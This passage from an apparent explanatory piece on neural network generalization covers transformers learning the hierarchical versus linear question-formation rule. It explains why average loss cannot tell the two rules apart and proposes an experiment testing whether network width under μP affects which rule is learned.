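Their other experiment had two definite rules. The transformers learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In "the dog that can swim does bark", the correct rule moves "does", the auxiliary of the main clause, while a simpler rule moves "can", the first auxiliary in the sentence. All the training questions fitted both rules. With three layers, most networks applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 networks followed the correct rule on every test sentence,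 but some followed the simpler one. All the networks had a width of 512, so the experiment cannot show whether width affects which rule a network learns.

Average loss cannot show which rule a network follows either. If every training example fits both rules, a network can reach the same loss with either. Even if one example in 100,000 distinguishes them, and following the wrong rule adds 5 to the loss on that example, the average rises by only 0.00005, which is far too little to notice among the ordinary differences between runs. A narrow network may also follow the same rule as a wide one but have a higher loss because it has learned fewer rare facts.

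A direct test could train networks on the question task at a fixed depth of six layers, with widths from 128 to 2,048. All networks would use μP and see the same fresh sentences at each step, in the same order. Training would continue well after the average losses had separated across widths. At regular intervals, the experimenters would record which rule each network followed on sentences that distinguish the two rules. About 120 networks at each width would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 70 to 85 percent in the share following the correct rule.

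Researchers would need to compare the networks both after the same number of steps and at the same loss. If the share of networks following each rule differed between widths only in the first comparison, narrow networks would be slower to reach the same rule. If it also differed at equal loss, width would be affecting which rule they learn. In infinite-width theory, under μP with the data order and number of steps fixed, predictions become deterministic as width grows, so nearly all sufficiently wide networks should follow the same rule. A split that persisted at the largest widths would mean that those networks were still far from the limit, even if their average losses agreed.

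A second version could add a small, controlled number of training sentences that distinguish the rules. If the division found by Ghosh and colleagues extends to the choice between rules, narrow and wide networks should learn the same rule when these sentences are common enough to affect the leading directions, and differ more often when they are rare.
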